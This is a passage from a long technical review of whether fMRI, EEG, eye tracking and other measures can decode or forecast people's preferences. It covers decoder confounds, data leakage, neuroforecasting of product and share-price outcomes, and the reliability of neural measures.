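In the card game that Chang and colleagues used for training, a win appeared as a green arrow pointing up and a loss as a red arrow pointing down, so a whole-brain decoder could score well just by telling green from red. Chang and colleagues recognised that their signature might depend on visual information, and trained a second version using only regions that Neurosynth links to reward, which contain 3% of the voxels. This version was less accurate on the card game, at 81%, but it did better than the full signature on taste, responding more to the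 milkshake than to the tasteless liquid in 65% of the teenagers. Unlike the restricted version, the full signature also responded more to unpleasant pictures than to neutral ones, in 67% of people.

The researchers also tested the full signature on tasks that should have little to do with reward. They took a failure to score above 50% as evidence that the signature was specific to reward. But a score far below 50% means that the signature responds differently to the two conditions, in the opposite direction from the one tested. When they compared short stories with arithmetic, the score was 10%, so activity looked more like reward during the arithmetic in 90% of people. When they compared thinking about one's own preferences with judging the properties of a font, activity looked more like reward during the font task in 85% of people. The volunteers may have found arithmetic and fonts more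 rewarding, but it is more likely that the signature responds to something besides reward. Someone who used it to infer which task people had enjoyed could therefore reach a wrong conclusion with high confidence.

A decoder can also detect movement rather than preference. If volunteers always accept an offer with one finger and refuse it with another, a whole-brain decoder can predict their answer from activity in the motor cortex. Researchers can prevent this by switching the buttons at random, or by scanning people before they know they will have to choose, as Smith and colleagues did.

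Even without such confounds, a decoder may use information that the brain does not. J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein criticise the assumption, which they call the decoder's dictum, that a pattern of brain activity represents any information a decoder can extract from it. In the snack example, the computer subtracts voxel B from voxel A, but the woman's brain may not perform that subtraction. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue that researchers should also connect the decoded information to behaviour, for instance by showing that people decide faster when their brain activity is further from the decoder's dividing line.

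A stronger test is to change the pattern and see whether the preference changes with it. Researchers in Japan did this with neurofeedback, which shows people how closely their brain activity matches a target. While volunteers looked at faces they felt neutral about, the researchers induced a pattern in the cingulate cortex associated with either higher or lower preference. The volunteers' liking for the faces rose or fell to match the pattern. This suggests that the brain uses the pattern, or something that accompanies it, to form preferences.

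Decoding a choice also doesn't show whether it comes from a preference or a habit, which a value learner needs to know. *Task-Evoked Whole-Brain Functional Connectivity Predicts Post-Training Go-Choice Bias After Food Go/No-Go Training* is about training in which people press a button for some foods and hold back for others. This can make them more likely to choose the foods they pressed for, perhaps because they now value those foods more or because they have learned an automatic response. The researchers looked for connections between brain regions that predict the strength of this effect, but they acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between the two explanations.

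### Pretrained models

Decoders of preference usually have few labelled examples to learn from. A newer approach is to pretrain a large neural network on unlabelled scans and then adapt it to a particular problem. BrainLM, which a team at Yale introduced in 2023, learned from 6,700 hours of fMRI recordings by filling in hidden parts. NeuroSTORM, introduced in 2025, learned from scans of more than 50,000 people. The teams tested these models on problems such as predicting a person's age or symptoms, or identifying the task a person was doing, but not on predicting which of two items someone would choose.

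The HKU Bulletin (May 2026), a University of Hong Kong publication, reported on three studies of AI-inspired decoders for emotion. According to the research leader, these decoders can precisely read out how people consciously experience emotions. Even if they can, they would need a separate test on choices before anyone used them to predict preferences.

Pretraining could improve value decoding by teaching a network to recognise noise from breathing, head movement and other sources. This would be especially useful if Lee and colleagues are right that good decoders work largely by cancelling noise. But a network can't recover information that the scan did not record, and a more flexible network may also be better at predicting choices from signals related to the colour of an arrow or the movement of a finger, rather than from preference. A pretrained network would still need labelled choices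 to learn which patterns go with preference, and Lee's results suggest that those choices should come from many different tasks.

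## Can EEG and other cheap measures predict preferences?

EEG is much cheaper than a brain scanner. *Machines learn neuromarketing* (Hakim, Klorfeld and colleagues, 2021) puts the price of a decent portable headset at about $10,000, plus $20 a person for gel, electrodes and the volunteer's fee. Eye trackers and heart-rate sensors don't need a scanner either, and a computer can time people's answers for free. All of these compete with online questionnaires, which cost about $2 per response by the same estimate.

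### What researchers take from the EEG

An event-related potential is the voltage in the moments after an event, such as a product appearing on a screen, averaged over many repetitions. Suppose a woman's brain response to a chocolate bar is 5 millionths of a volt and the background noise is 20. Averaging 64 viewings divides the noise by eight, to 2.5, so the response becomes visible. Researchers name the peaks and dips in the average by their direction and timing, so the N200 is a negative dip about 200 milliseconds after the event. Psychologists usually link it to conflict or surprise.

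EEG also contains rhythms, and band power is their strength within a range of frequencies. From slow to fast, the bands are delta (below 4 cycles per second), theta (4–7), alpha (8–12), beta (roughly 13–30) and gamma (faster still). Alpha tends to weaken where the cortex is active, so researchers treat weak alpha at the back of the head, over the visual areas, as a sign of attention.

Frontal asymmetry compares alpha on the two sides of the forehead. Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures*, calculated it as

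asymmetry = ln(alpha power at F4) − ln(alpha power at F3)

Electrode F4 is on the right and F3 is in the matching position on the left. If alpha power is 12 on the right and 10 on the left, the asymmetry is 0.18. The left side has less alpha, so it is presumably more active. Some psychologists interpret this as pleasant emotion, while others interpret it as an urge to approach, whether or not the emotion is pleasant. Anger can also make people want to approach, so under the second interpretation, an advert that infuriated the woman could produce the same 0.18 as one she loved.

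The fourth measure is the similarity between viewers' EEG signals. Researchers correlate one person's EEG during a film with the average of everyone else's. If the film holds the whole audience's attention, their signals should rise and fall together. Similarity is therefore a plausible sign of engagement, but it doesn't establish preference, because people can be just as engaged by something unpleasant, such as a car crash, as by a product they want to buy.

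None of these measures can isolate activity in the ventral striatum. It is far from the scalp, and voltage weakens with distance. Its neurons also don't line up side by side as the pyramidal cells of the cortex do, so their currents largely cancel out. Any faint signal that did reach the scalp would be mixed with much stronger signals from the cortex, and adding electrodes doesn't solve this. An EEG measure may still rise and fall with activity in the striatum, but researchers can only establish that by recording both.

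### Products and film trailers

Telpaz, Webb and Levy (2015), in *Using EEG to Predict Consumers' Future Choices*, tried to rank products for each person before that person had made any choices. Volunteers looked at products one at a time and, according to the Rotman School of Management, thought about how much each was worth to them. They chose between pairs of the same products only at the end. At an electrode over the middle of the forehead, preferred products produced a larger N200 and weaker theta, and these differences predicted the later choices. The predictions were more accurate when the difference in EEG between two products was bigger. Levy's team had seen the same pattern with fMRI.

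The result shows that EEG recorded before a choice contains some information about it. But a researcher who relied on reverse inference and knew only the usual interpretation of the N200 might have wrongly concluded that people felt conflicted about the products they liked best. Hakim and colleagues also point out that the experiment did not test whether EEG predicted choices better than asking people about the products would have.

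Boksem and Smidts (2015), in *Brain responses to movie trailers predict individual preferences for movies*, recorded EEG while people watched film trailers, and collected ratings, willingness to pay and each person's ranking of the films. Beta power was related to the individual's own preferences, and gamma power to the films' commercial success, in both cases beyond what stated preferences explained. Someone's beta power could therefore help show which film that person would pick, but gamma power averaged over the group is little help in predicting any one member's choice.

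Hakim and colleagues list this study among those that fitted a model to all the data without holding any back for testing, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on a new film. Muscles in the face and scalp also produce electrical activity at gamma frequencies, so EEG could pick up more "gamma" from an audience that smiles at a trailer than from one that sits still.

Boksem's group later analysed five sets of trailer recordings together. According to New Neuromarketing's *Can Brain Waves Predict Box Office Movie Success*, these covered 188 people and 161 trailers, and gamma activity was again the strongest predictor of ticket sales. This makes it less likely that the link was a fluke, but the gamma signal could still come from the facial muscles people use to smile.

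The number of films matters as much as the number of viewers. Barnett and Cerf recorded brain activity from 58 people in a commercial cinema and reported that the similarity in activity between viewers predicted how well people remembered a trailer and how many tickets the film sold. But they used only 13 trailers. If a measure has an observed correlation of 0.6 with sales across 13 films, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.87.

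### What EEG adds to a questionnaire

Hakim and colleagues tested whether EEG helps a company that already uses questionnaires. They analysed data from 31 people who wore an eight-electrode headset while watching comedy sketches interrupted by adverts for six food products. Each person saw each advert three times. They then answered a standard advertising questionnaire and chose between every pair of products six times, knowing that they would receive the product they picked on one randomly chosen trial. From the EEG, the researchers calculated power, left-right asymmetry and similarity to other viewers' EEG in each of five frequency bands, for 15 measures in all.

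The first task was to tell each person's favourite product from their least favourite. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 64.4% |
| EEG | 66.3% |
| Both | 68.5% |

Adding EEG raised accuracy by about four percentage points. With 31 people and two products each, there were 62 cases to predict, so the gain is two or three more correct predictions. The researchers averaged the results over 10,000 random splits of the data, which makes the figures less dependent on any one split but doesn't increase the sample size.

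The questionnaire was also a weak benchmark. It mixed questions about the advert with questions about the product, and the researchers condensed the answers into three scores. In Smith's snack experiment, simple ratings of each snack matched 85% of choices, including choices between snacks that people liked about equally. People gave those ratings after choosing, which probably increased the agreement. Even so, a company that wants to improve on 64% might gain more from asking a more direct question than from buying an EEG headset.

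A person's favourite and least favourite products are also the easiest to tell apart. When Hakim and colleagues tried to distinguish the products each person ranked third and fourth, no combination of measures worked. They acknowledge that this is a problem for marketers, who usually want to compare similar versions of the same product.

The researchers then tried to predict each person's full ranking. They scored the predictions by root mean square error, which measures how many places a prediction typically misses by and counts large misses more heavily. Adding EEG to the questionnaire cut the error from 2.39 to 1.91, a reduction of 20%. But ranking every product 3, without using any data, would miss by 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 places, for an error of 1.78. Random guesses score about 2.4, so a model can do much better than random just by predicting ranks near the middle. The error score therefore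 can't show whether this model also learned something about the order of the products.

Asymmetry in beta and gamma was related to people's rankings, but alpha asymmetry, which theory favours and which has decades of research behind it, had no detectable relationship with them. Hakim and colleagues declined to say what mental process any of this reflected, citing Poldrack's argument about reverse inference. That is sensible if the only goal is prediction, but it leaves less reason to expect the same weights to work in another experiment.

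### Six ways to test a commercial

Venkatraman and colleagues ran the widest comparison of methods, using 37 television commercials, each 30 seconds long, for 15 brands. They divided 277 people into four groups. One group of 186 filled in surveys, and 80 of these also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures from a commercial when the pictures share a response key with pleasant or unpleasant words. Another 29 people watched the commercials while equipment recorded their eye movements, heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, which rises when they sweat. A further 33 watched in an fMRI scanner and 29 wore EEG caps. Because the groups contained different people, the study compares averages for each commercial and can't show which method best reveals one viewer's preference.

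The outcome was advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in advertising. A typical value was 0.14, so showing a commercial 10% more often would raise sales by about 1.4%. The researchers could obtain elasticities for only 26 of the commercials. Some estimates were very uncertain, such as one of 0.41 with a standard error of 0.27. One company supplied its own figures without disclosing how it calculated them.

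Surveys were by far the best single method. The researchers then added each of the other methods to the surveys in turn. The table gives the adjusted R², which is the share of the variation in elasticity that a model accounts for, minus a penalty for each extra measure, so adding a useless measure can lower it.

| Measures in the model | People analysed for the added method | Adjusted R² | p-value for the improvement |
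|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | | 0.54 | |
| Surveys and implicit test | 58 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Surveys and eye tracking | 29 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Surveys and EEG | 29 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Surveys and heart rate, breathing and skin conductance | 29 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Surveys and fMRI | 29 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

Only fMRI significantly improved predictions when added to the surveys, and within the fMRI data only ventral striatum activity did. That activity, which EEG can't isolate, had almost no correlation with how much people said they liked the commercials, so it could supply information that the surveys lacked.

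The rise from 0.54 to 0.86 isn't decisive, because the fMRI model used 19 coefficients to fit 26 commercials. With 26 coefficients, it could have fitted them perfectly, whatever the data. The adjusted R² and the p-value account for the number of coefficients in principle, but with so few commercials, a few unusual ones could change the result. After correcting for the five methods tested, the p-value was just over 0.05. The researchers also didn't use the model to forecast the elasticity of a commercial it hadn't been fitted to, so the table shows only how well the models explained past sales.

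The small sample weakens the negative results too. Bryan Bollinger, one of the researchers, told the Fuqua School of Business that they may not have had enough data to detect what the other methods add. On their own, EEG and eye tracking were moderate predictors of elasticity, which suggests that they picked up much of the same information as the surveys. Venkatraman and colleagues also averaged the EEG over all 30 seconds of each commercial. This discarded the precise timing that is EEG's main advantage and could have hidden a strong response to the moment when the brand appeared.

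### Eyes, hearts and hesitation

An eye tracker bounces infrared light off the eye to record where a person looks and for how long. This directly measures visual attention, and in Venkatraman's study people kept their eyes on the screen more during commercials that scored well for liking (a correlation of 0.38). But it is an ambiguous measure of preference. The man in the café may stare at the soup on the menu because he wants it, or because it is listed first and misspelt. Attention can also shift preferences, as Hayden and Niv noted, so a long look may be a cause of his choice rather than a sign of an existing preference.

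Pupils widen when people are aroused, and most eye trackers measure them at no extra cost. But pupils also respond to light, and Venkatraman and colleagues dropped pupil size from their analysis because the commercials differed in brightness. Researchers can show pictures of equal brightness in a laboratory, but they can't control brightness this way in a shop or a living room. Even when brightness is controlled, pupil size has the same weakness as other signs of salience, because both desire and disgust can widen the pupils.

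Skin conductance also rises with both good and bad excitement, and in this study it was unrelated to any of the survey answers. Heart rate, which tends to slow when people pay attention, slowed more during commercials that people liked (a correlation of 0.37) and that made them keener to buy (0.46). This is encouraging for cases where viewers can't be surveyed, but otherwise heart rate is mostly a noisier version of their answers, which would explain why adding the bodily measures to the surveys didn't help.

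Response time is probably the best value of the cheap measures, because any computer that records a choice can also record how long it took. People generally choose faster when they like one option much more than the other. Suppose a woman picks soup over a sandwich in 0.7 seconds, then a sandwich over a salad in 3 seconds. Her choices give only the order of her preferences, but the times suggest that the gap between soup and sandwich is larger, so a higher price for the chosen item would be less likely to change her first choice than her second. A slow answer can also mean that she was distracted or reading a long label, so her times are more useful when compared with her own usual speed than with someone else's.

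Hakim and colleagues estimate that an EEG experiment like theirs costs $5,600 for 30 people, not counting the headset. The same money would buy about 2,800 online questionnaires. They argue that the expense is trivial next to a $1 million advertising budget, and it is worth paying if EEG improves the decision. A fair test would compare EEG with a survey that used the same $5,600 for better questions and more respondents.

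### How a decoder can score above 90%

Some machine-learning papers report that EEG can distinguish products people like from products they don't with more than 90% accuracy. Hakim and colleagues achieved 68.5% on the easiest comparison, a score they describe as high for tests on held-out data. A common reason for scores above 90% is data leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data.

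Suppose a woman looks at ten products for four seconds each and likes five of them. Ten examples are too few to train a decoder, so the researchers cut the recording of each viewing into eight half-second windows, for a total of 80. All eight windows from one viewing carry the same label. The researchers train the decoder on 64 randomly chosen windows and test it on the other 16.

Her EEG drifts during the session as the gel dries and her attention wanders, so windows from the same viewing resemble each other. For each test window, a simple decoder finds the most similar training window and copies its label. Say the closest match comes from the same viewing 90% of the time. Those answers are all correct. The other matches come from the nine remaining products, four of which share the right label, so 44% of those answers are correct too. Overall accuracy is

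0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 44% = 94%

The decoder would still score 94% if the researchers had drawn lots to decide which five products to call "liked", so its score doesn't depend on what she likes. If they had trained it on some products and tested it on others, its accuracy would have fallen to the level of guessing.

A decoder can also score well by recognising the person. If a woman likes eight products out of ten and a man likes two, a decoder that identifies whose EEG it has can always predict "likes it" for her and "dislikes it" for him, and be right 80% of the time. Recognising the product can help in the same way if most people like chocolate and few like liquorice. Which shortcuts a decoder can use depends on whether the researchers hold back trials, people or products for testing.

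| Data held back for the test | What the decoder could still recognise |
|---|---|
| Random windows | The viewing, the product and the person |
| Some products for each person, with other people's recordings of those products left in training | The product and the person |
| All recordings from some people | The product |
| All recordings from some people and of some products | Neither |

Hakim and colleagues knew about leakage and kept all three viewings of an advert together, which prevents the error in the example of the 80 windows. But every person and every advert still appeared in the training data. The researchers argued that recognising the adverts would not help much because people disagreed about the products. That was true of five of the six products, but the sixth, a sweet, was clearly more popular than the rest, so recognising its advert would have helped a decoder pick out favourites.

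The problem is worse for their predictions of how the adverts ranked on YouTube and among 172 people who watched them online. Each advert's rank was the same for everyone who wore the headset, so a decoder that learned to recognise the six adverts from their brightness or pace could have matched each one to its rank. Hakim and colleagues say that this interpretation is hard to rule out with so few products. Their reported improvements of about 13% are therefore weak evidence that EEG could forecast the success of a new advert.

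Many studies do not test their models. Of the seven earlier EEG studies that Hakim and colleagues compare with their own, five fitted models without testing them. In a 2018 review, Hakim and Levy concluded that the research still lacked a common method and conclusive results.

Accuracy in Smith's fMRI experiment was over 80% in the group tested on familiar snacks and 61% in the group tested on new ones. Even with new snacks, the decoder had learned from earlier choices by the same person. A shop using a headset to test a new product on a first-time customer would have no earlier choices by that customer or about that product to train the decoder on.

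## Why can a few scanned brains forecast what a market will buy?

Neuroforecasting tries to predict how many people will buy a new product, rather than what a particular customer will choose. Researchers scan a small group, usually about 30 people, and average their brain activity for each product. In several experiments, these averages correlated with the choices of a much larger population, even though the scanned people's own choices and ratings did not. This is puzzling because if the volunteers' brain activity reflects what makes a product sell, one would expect their choices to reflect it too.

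### From songs to crowdfunding

The first such result came from data collected for a study of peer influence, in which teenagers listened to clips of unknown songs in a scanner. Gregory Berns and Sara Moore later checked how the songs had sold. *Predicting Sales of New Consumer Packaged Products with fMRI* (Varga, Tusche and colleagues, 2021) reports that there were 27 listeners and sales figures for 87 songs. Berns and Moore's results, published in 2012, showed that activity in the ventral striatum helped to predict sales over the three years after the scans, while the listeners' ratings did not correlate significantly with sales. Other teams then reported similar results for anti-smoking campaigns, small loans and, in Venkatraman's study, television commercials.

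Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, directly compared individuals' choices with the market's. They showed 30 people 36 documentary film projects from Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website where a project gets its money only if pledges reach a target. Each volunteer had $5 and decided whether to support each project, knowing that one decision would count. Afterwards, the volunteers rated how much they liked each project and how likely it was to succeed. The campaigns were still running, so nobody knew the outcomes.

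| What the model had to predict | Behaviour | Brain regions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one volunteer would support a project | 86.4% | 57.8% | 85.7% |
| Whether the project reached its target on Kickstarter | 52.9% | 59.1% | 56.5% |

"Behaviour" means ratings in the first row, and ratings and choices in the second. Ratings predicted individual choices much better than brain activity did, and adding brain activity did not improve the predictions. For the market, behaviour was barely better than guessing, and brain activity was slightly better than behaviour. Activity in the MPFC helped to predict individual choices but not Kickstarter outcomes, while activity in the NAcc helped to predict both. In a second experiment, with 32 new people and 36 new projects, behaviour predicted market outcomes with 55.8% accuracy and brain activity with 61.1%.

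These margins are small. Genevsky and colleagues report that 59.1% was significantly above chance, but that is about 21 of 36 projects, and guessing would get at least 21 right about one time in five. In the second experiment, 22 of the 36 projects failed, so forecasting failure every time would also have scored 61.1%.

In the first experiment, the type of picture would have predicted which projects reached their target at least as well as brain activity did. Projects illustrated with a face succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 50% for text and 17% for places. Guessing "yes" for faces, "no" for places and at random for text would have been right about 72% of the time, although nobody could have been sure of that rule in advance. A decoder using the whole brain was right 67% of the time. The NAcc result remained when the researchers allowed for the type of picture, so faces don't explain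 all of it.

The researchers chose the location of the NAcc in advance, but not when to measure its activity. They first compared activity for successful and unsuccessful projects, then used the time points where the two differed. This makes the relationship look stronger than it would if they had chosen the time points beforehand.

### A shared part and an individual part

Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, offer an explanation. They divide the value, or utility, of option *o* to person *i* into two parts:

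*U*ᵢₒ = *V*ₐₒ + *V*ᵢₒ

Here *V*ₐₒ is the part that is the same for everyone, and *V*ᵢₒ is the individual part. Under this proposal, the NAcc reflects an early emotional reaction that most people share. The MPFC then combines this reaction with personal considerations, such as memories and plans, and the choice reflects both. For example, two people may both like the smell of soup, but the one who has already had lunch may be less likely to buy it.

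A hypothetical example shows how brain scans could forecast a market better than the scanned people's own choices do. Suppose students make up a fifth of the audience for two films, one about whales and one about a rock band, and that students like the band film more than other people do.

| | Whale film | Band film |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value | 6 | 4 |
| Value to students | 4 | 6 |
| Value to everyone else | 6.5 | 3.5 |

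Researchers recruit 36 students, who all choose the band film. The other four-fifths of the audience choose the whale film, so a forecast based on the students' choices is wrong. If each student's NAcc activity reflects only the shared value, plus measurement noise with a standard deviation of 6, the whale film produces the higher signal in a single student only 59% of the time. Averaging over 36 students divides the noise by six, and the whale film then has the higher average signal 92% of the time.

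The same signal would predict what one of these students will watch less accurately than chance, because it points to the whale film 59% of the time and every student prefers the band film.

The example assumes that the students' tastes all lean the same way. If their tastes varied at random, averaging their ratings would remove those differences too. With a standard deviation of 3 for individual taste, the average rating would be off by about 0.5 and the average scan by about 1, so ratings would forecast better. Scans can forecast better only if the volunteers are unlike the market, or if people's tastes vary more than the scanner's noise does. The second condition is hard to meet, given Webb and colleagues' large estimate of measurement error.

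### Testing the explanation

Genevsky and colleagues tested this account on scans from two earlier experiments. They had scanned 37 people looking at 36 crowdfunding projects and kept 32 of those people for analysis. They had also scanned 40 people watching 32 YouTube videos and kept 33. They then recruited two new online samples to represent the market. In one, 2,956 people chose between pairs of the projects. In the other, 992 people watched the first 15 seconds of each video and said whether they wanted to see more.

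The researchers also sorted the online samples by how closely people resembled the scanned volunteers in age, education, employment and other characteristics. The table shows the share of variation in an online sample's preferences (R²) that each model accounted for.

| Online sample | Scanned people's choices | Their brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdfunding, everyone | 0.099 | 0.252 | 0.311 |
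| Crowdfunding, most similar quarter | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.356 |
| Crowdfunding, least similar quarter | 0.076 | 0.231 | 0.273 |
| Videos, everyone | 0.005 | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0.004 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Videos, least similar quarter | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.272 |

The crowdfunding results fit the explanation well. The volunteers' brain activity forecast the preferences of people like them and people unlike them about equally well. Their choices did almost as well for people like them, but much worse for people unlike them. The video results fit less well, because the volunteers' choices didn't forecast the preferences of even the people most like them. For the least similar quarter, the relationship was slightly reversed. Something besides an unrepresentative sample must have weakened the link between the volunteers' choices and other people's preferences, perhaps the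 difference between the tasks in the scanner and online.

The brain model had an advantage because it used two measures, NAcc and MPFC activity, while the behavioural model used one. After correcting for this, the brain model's R² is about 0.21 against the behavioural model's 0.07 for crowdfunding, and 0.16 against less than zero for videos, so most of the gap remains. But in crowdfunding, the volunteers' choices narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062), so it would be misleading to say that only brain activity had predictive value. The online participants were new, but the researchers measured R² on the same projects and videos they had used to fit the models, so these figures are not out-of-sample forecasts.

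The online samples were also a poor substitute for the real market, since their preferences correlated at only 0.12 with outcomes on Kickstarter and 0.24 with those on YouTube. Knutson's group had already reported that NAcc activity forecast the real outcomes, and now it forecast the online samples' choices as well. NAcc activity may reflect what little the two outcomes have in common, but because they agree so weakly, one of the apparent forecasts may also be due to chance.

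### Groceries and cars

In *Do fMRI Data Improve Predictions of Product Adoption by Store Managers*, Albuquerque, Tusche and colleagues (2026) ran a more practical test, using supermarket sales from a large German retailer. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *When Brain Scans Beat Surveys (and When They Don't)*, they scanned 44 people making real purchase decisions about 56 foods and drinks, surveyed 1,451 customers, and tried to forecast sales in nearly 7,000 shops. Adding brain activity to data on prices and promotions improved sales forecasts by about 18%. The gain was largest, and statistically significant, for products that customers considered innovative.

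Surveys were better than scans at forecasting which products shop managers would stock, and adding scans helped little. The most useful survey question was whether *other people* would buy the product. This asks directly about the shared part of value, but it isn't always reliable. The volunteers' ratings of how likely each Kickstarter project was to succeed had no detectable relationship with the actual outcomes.

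Survey answers from the 44 people in the laboratory forecast just as well as answers from the 1,451 customers, whom the researchers had selected to match the retailer's clientele. This result counts against the idea that scans help because volunteers are unrepresentative. If unrepresentative tastes were the main problem with the laboratory group's answers, the customers' answers should have forecast better.

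In a 2021 working paper, an earlier version of this study, Varga and colleagues fitted their models to 34 older products and tested them on 17 newer ones. This was a stricter test than the ones used for the crowdfunding and video models. The errors below are average percentages of actual sales.

| Information used | Average error for the 17 newer products |
|---|---|
| Average sales of older products | 84% |
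| Survey | 81% |
| Prices, promotions and product type | 69% |
| Brain activity | 60% |
| Survey and brain activity | 85% |
| Prices, promotions, product type and brain activity | 55% |
| All of these and volunteers' purchase decisions | 51% |

Brain activity was the most useful single source, but the details are less reassuring. Products sold less if they produced more activity in the ventral striatum when people first saw them, the reverse of the result for songs and crowdfunding. A few seconds later, with the price on the screen, more activity in the same region went with higher sales. Seventeen products is also a very small sample. Moving the cutoff date between older and newer products by four weeks cut the brain model's error from 60% to 37%, mainly because it changed which products were in the test.

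Varga and colleagues also scanned people too late to make a true forecast. They ran the scans in the summer of 2018, and the sales they tried to predict had ended that January. Few people had bought the newer products, so familiarity may not have affected the results much, but a retailer would need the scans to predict sales before a launch. INSEAD Knowledge estimates that a €30,000 scanning study could save the retailer about €56,000 a year in stock costs, assuming the gain in accuracy carries over to future products.

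Familiarity may matter more for cars. At a 2025 Society for Neuroeconomics meeting, Shabnam Hakimi of the Toyota Research Institute presented a poster reporting that brain activity forecast market demand for vehicles, while people's stated preferences reflected past demand. People may say they like the cars they already see on the road, which would make their answers poor predictors of changes in taste. The programme lists the poster's title but no sample size or measure of accuracy, so the poster is a reason to test this idea but doesn't show that it is right.

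### Share prices

Forecasting share prices should be harder than forecasting sales. A film that most people like will find backers. When most investors like a share, however, its price should already be high, so knowing that they like it would help a forecast only if some of their demand had not yet affected the price.

In *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021) showed 34 people, mostly students, price graphs for 14 real companies and updated each graph ten times. Before each update, the volunteers decided whether to invest $1. Their decisions did not forecast the next day's price, but NAcc activity forecast whether it would rise or fall, and anterior insula activity forecast reversals, such as a fall after a rise. The researchers then published their plan for a second experiment before running it with 39 new people and 14 new companies. In their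 summary, they report that the insula result held up, but they do not report that the NAcc result did.

The Dutch study *Brain activity of professional investors signals future stock performance* (van Brussel, Boksem and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite pattern in professionals. It analysed scans of 34 investors with an average of about 19 years' experience in finance. They read detailed information about 44 anonymous companies and tried to predict which shares would beat their sector over the following year. Their predictions failed, but their NAcc activity was higher for the shares that went on to do well, and it predicted performance better than chance in cross-validation.

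This could be a real effect over a longer period. But the researchers measured three brain regions during each of five screens of information, giving 15 measures for 44 companies. If the measures were independent and none was related to performance, there would still be about a 54% chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. The researchers had predicted an effect in the NAcc, which makes luck less likely, but they still tested that region on five screens. To check the result, another team would need to choose the region and the screen in advance and test them on new companies.

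### How far to trust the pattern

Like the studies of film trailers, most of these experiments used few items. In an extreme case, *Multiple "buy buttons" in the brain* (Kühn, Strelow and Gallinat, 2016) forecast chocolate sales from brain responses to just six advertisements. With six items, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, which is implausibly strong. The researchers combined responses from eight brain regions and decided beforehand which should raise the forecast and which should lower it, which is good practice. However, *The Psychologist* reported that one of the researchers worked for Ferrero, which made the chocolate, and that the article had not disclosed this.

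The region whose activity forecasts the market also changes from study to study. It was the NAcc for crowdfunding, the vmPFC for anti-smoking campaigns and the insula for reversals in share prices. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that different markets may engage different regions, and that the insula might matter more for insurance, which people buy to avoid something bad. This is plausible, but it can explain almost any result after the fact. It is useful as a theory only when researchers name the region before they see the outcomes, as Stallen and colleagues did in their second experiment.

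Publication bias could make the pattern look stronger than it is. An experiment with 30 people and a few dozen products can easily miss a real effect or find a false one, and researchers are less likely to publish a failure. Independent replications would help, but Knutson is an author of the crowdfunding, video and first share-price studies. A different group ran the German retail study and also found brain activity useful for forecasting, but they found the puzzling negative relationship in the ventral striatum.

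Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, dealt with the shortage of items by pooling raw data from 16 fMRI datasets, covering 572 people and 739 persuasive messages. Their results support the theory that messages work partly through expected reward and social relevance, both for the people in the scanner and for larger audiences. The effects were stronger in some contexts than others, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*. Pooling makes it less likely that a few odd messages produced the pattern. But Knutson, Genevsky and several others who ran the earlier experiments are co-authors, so the analysis doesn't replace a replication by an outside team.

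### What the shared signal leaves out

Even if neuroforecasting works, it may reveal very little about what one person wants. Genevsky and colleagues measured how similar their volunteers' brain responses were using an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the group's average responses that comes from consistent differences between the projects or videos. In the crowdfunding experiment, the ICC was 0.44 for the nucleus accumbens (NAcc) and 0.27 for the medial prefrontal cortex (MPFC). In the video experiment, it was 0.41 for the NAcc and 0.20 for the MPFC. This supports the idea that people's NAcc responses are more alike than their MPFC responses.

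However, these figures describe the average of more than 30 people. If *R* is the ICC for the average of *n* people, the typical correlation between two individuals' responses is

*r* = *R* / (*n* − (*n* − 1)*R*)

With 32 people and an *R* of 0.44, *r* is about 0.02, so only about 2% of the variation in one volunteer's NAcc responses was common to the group. Averaging the responses cancelled most of the other variation, which made the shared part detectable.

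The other 98% includes scanner noise and anything particular to the individual. Averaging across people discards both, which helps a market forecast regardless of how much of each there is. But someone trying to learn one person's preferences needs the individual part. A successful market forecast is therefore no evidence that researchers could separate that part from the noise in a single person.

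A scan can predict a person's choices better than chance without revealing how their preferences differ from other people's. Some of the 57.8% accuracy in the crowdfunding experiment could have come from projects that most volunteers liked. In Knutson's shopping experiment, a product's average rating predicted a shopper's choice better than that shopper's own brain activity did. To find out whether a scan reveals individual differences, researchers would have to check whether it still predicts a person's choices after accounting for how popular each option is with everyone else.

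A café owner could use a signal shared across people to decide which new soup to put on the menu, but not to identify which customers can't stand celery.

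## How stable are a person's neural measures, and how much data do they need?

A brain scan can identify a customer who hates celery only if that customer's brain responds to celery in much the same way each time. If the response changes between Monday and Friday for reasons unrelated to celery, neither scan is much use. Test-retest reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when researchers repeat it. To estimate it, they scan the same people twice during the same task and compare the results.

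The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Genevsky's team used one to compare crowdfunding projects, but it more often compares people:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

Variance between people comes from lasting differences in how strongly they respond. Variance within people is how much each person's score changes between scans, excluding any change that everyone shares. Here are made-up responses of two brain regions to winning money.

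| | Region X, Monday | Region X, Friday | Region Y, Monday | Region Y, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Carla | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

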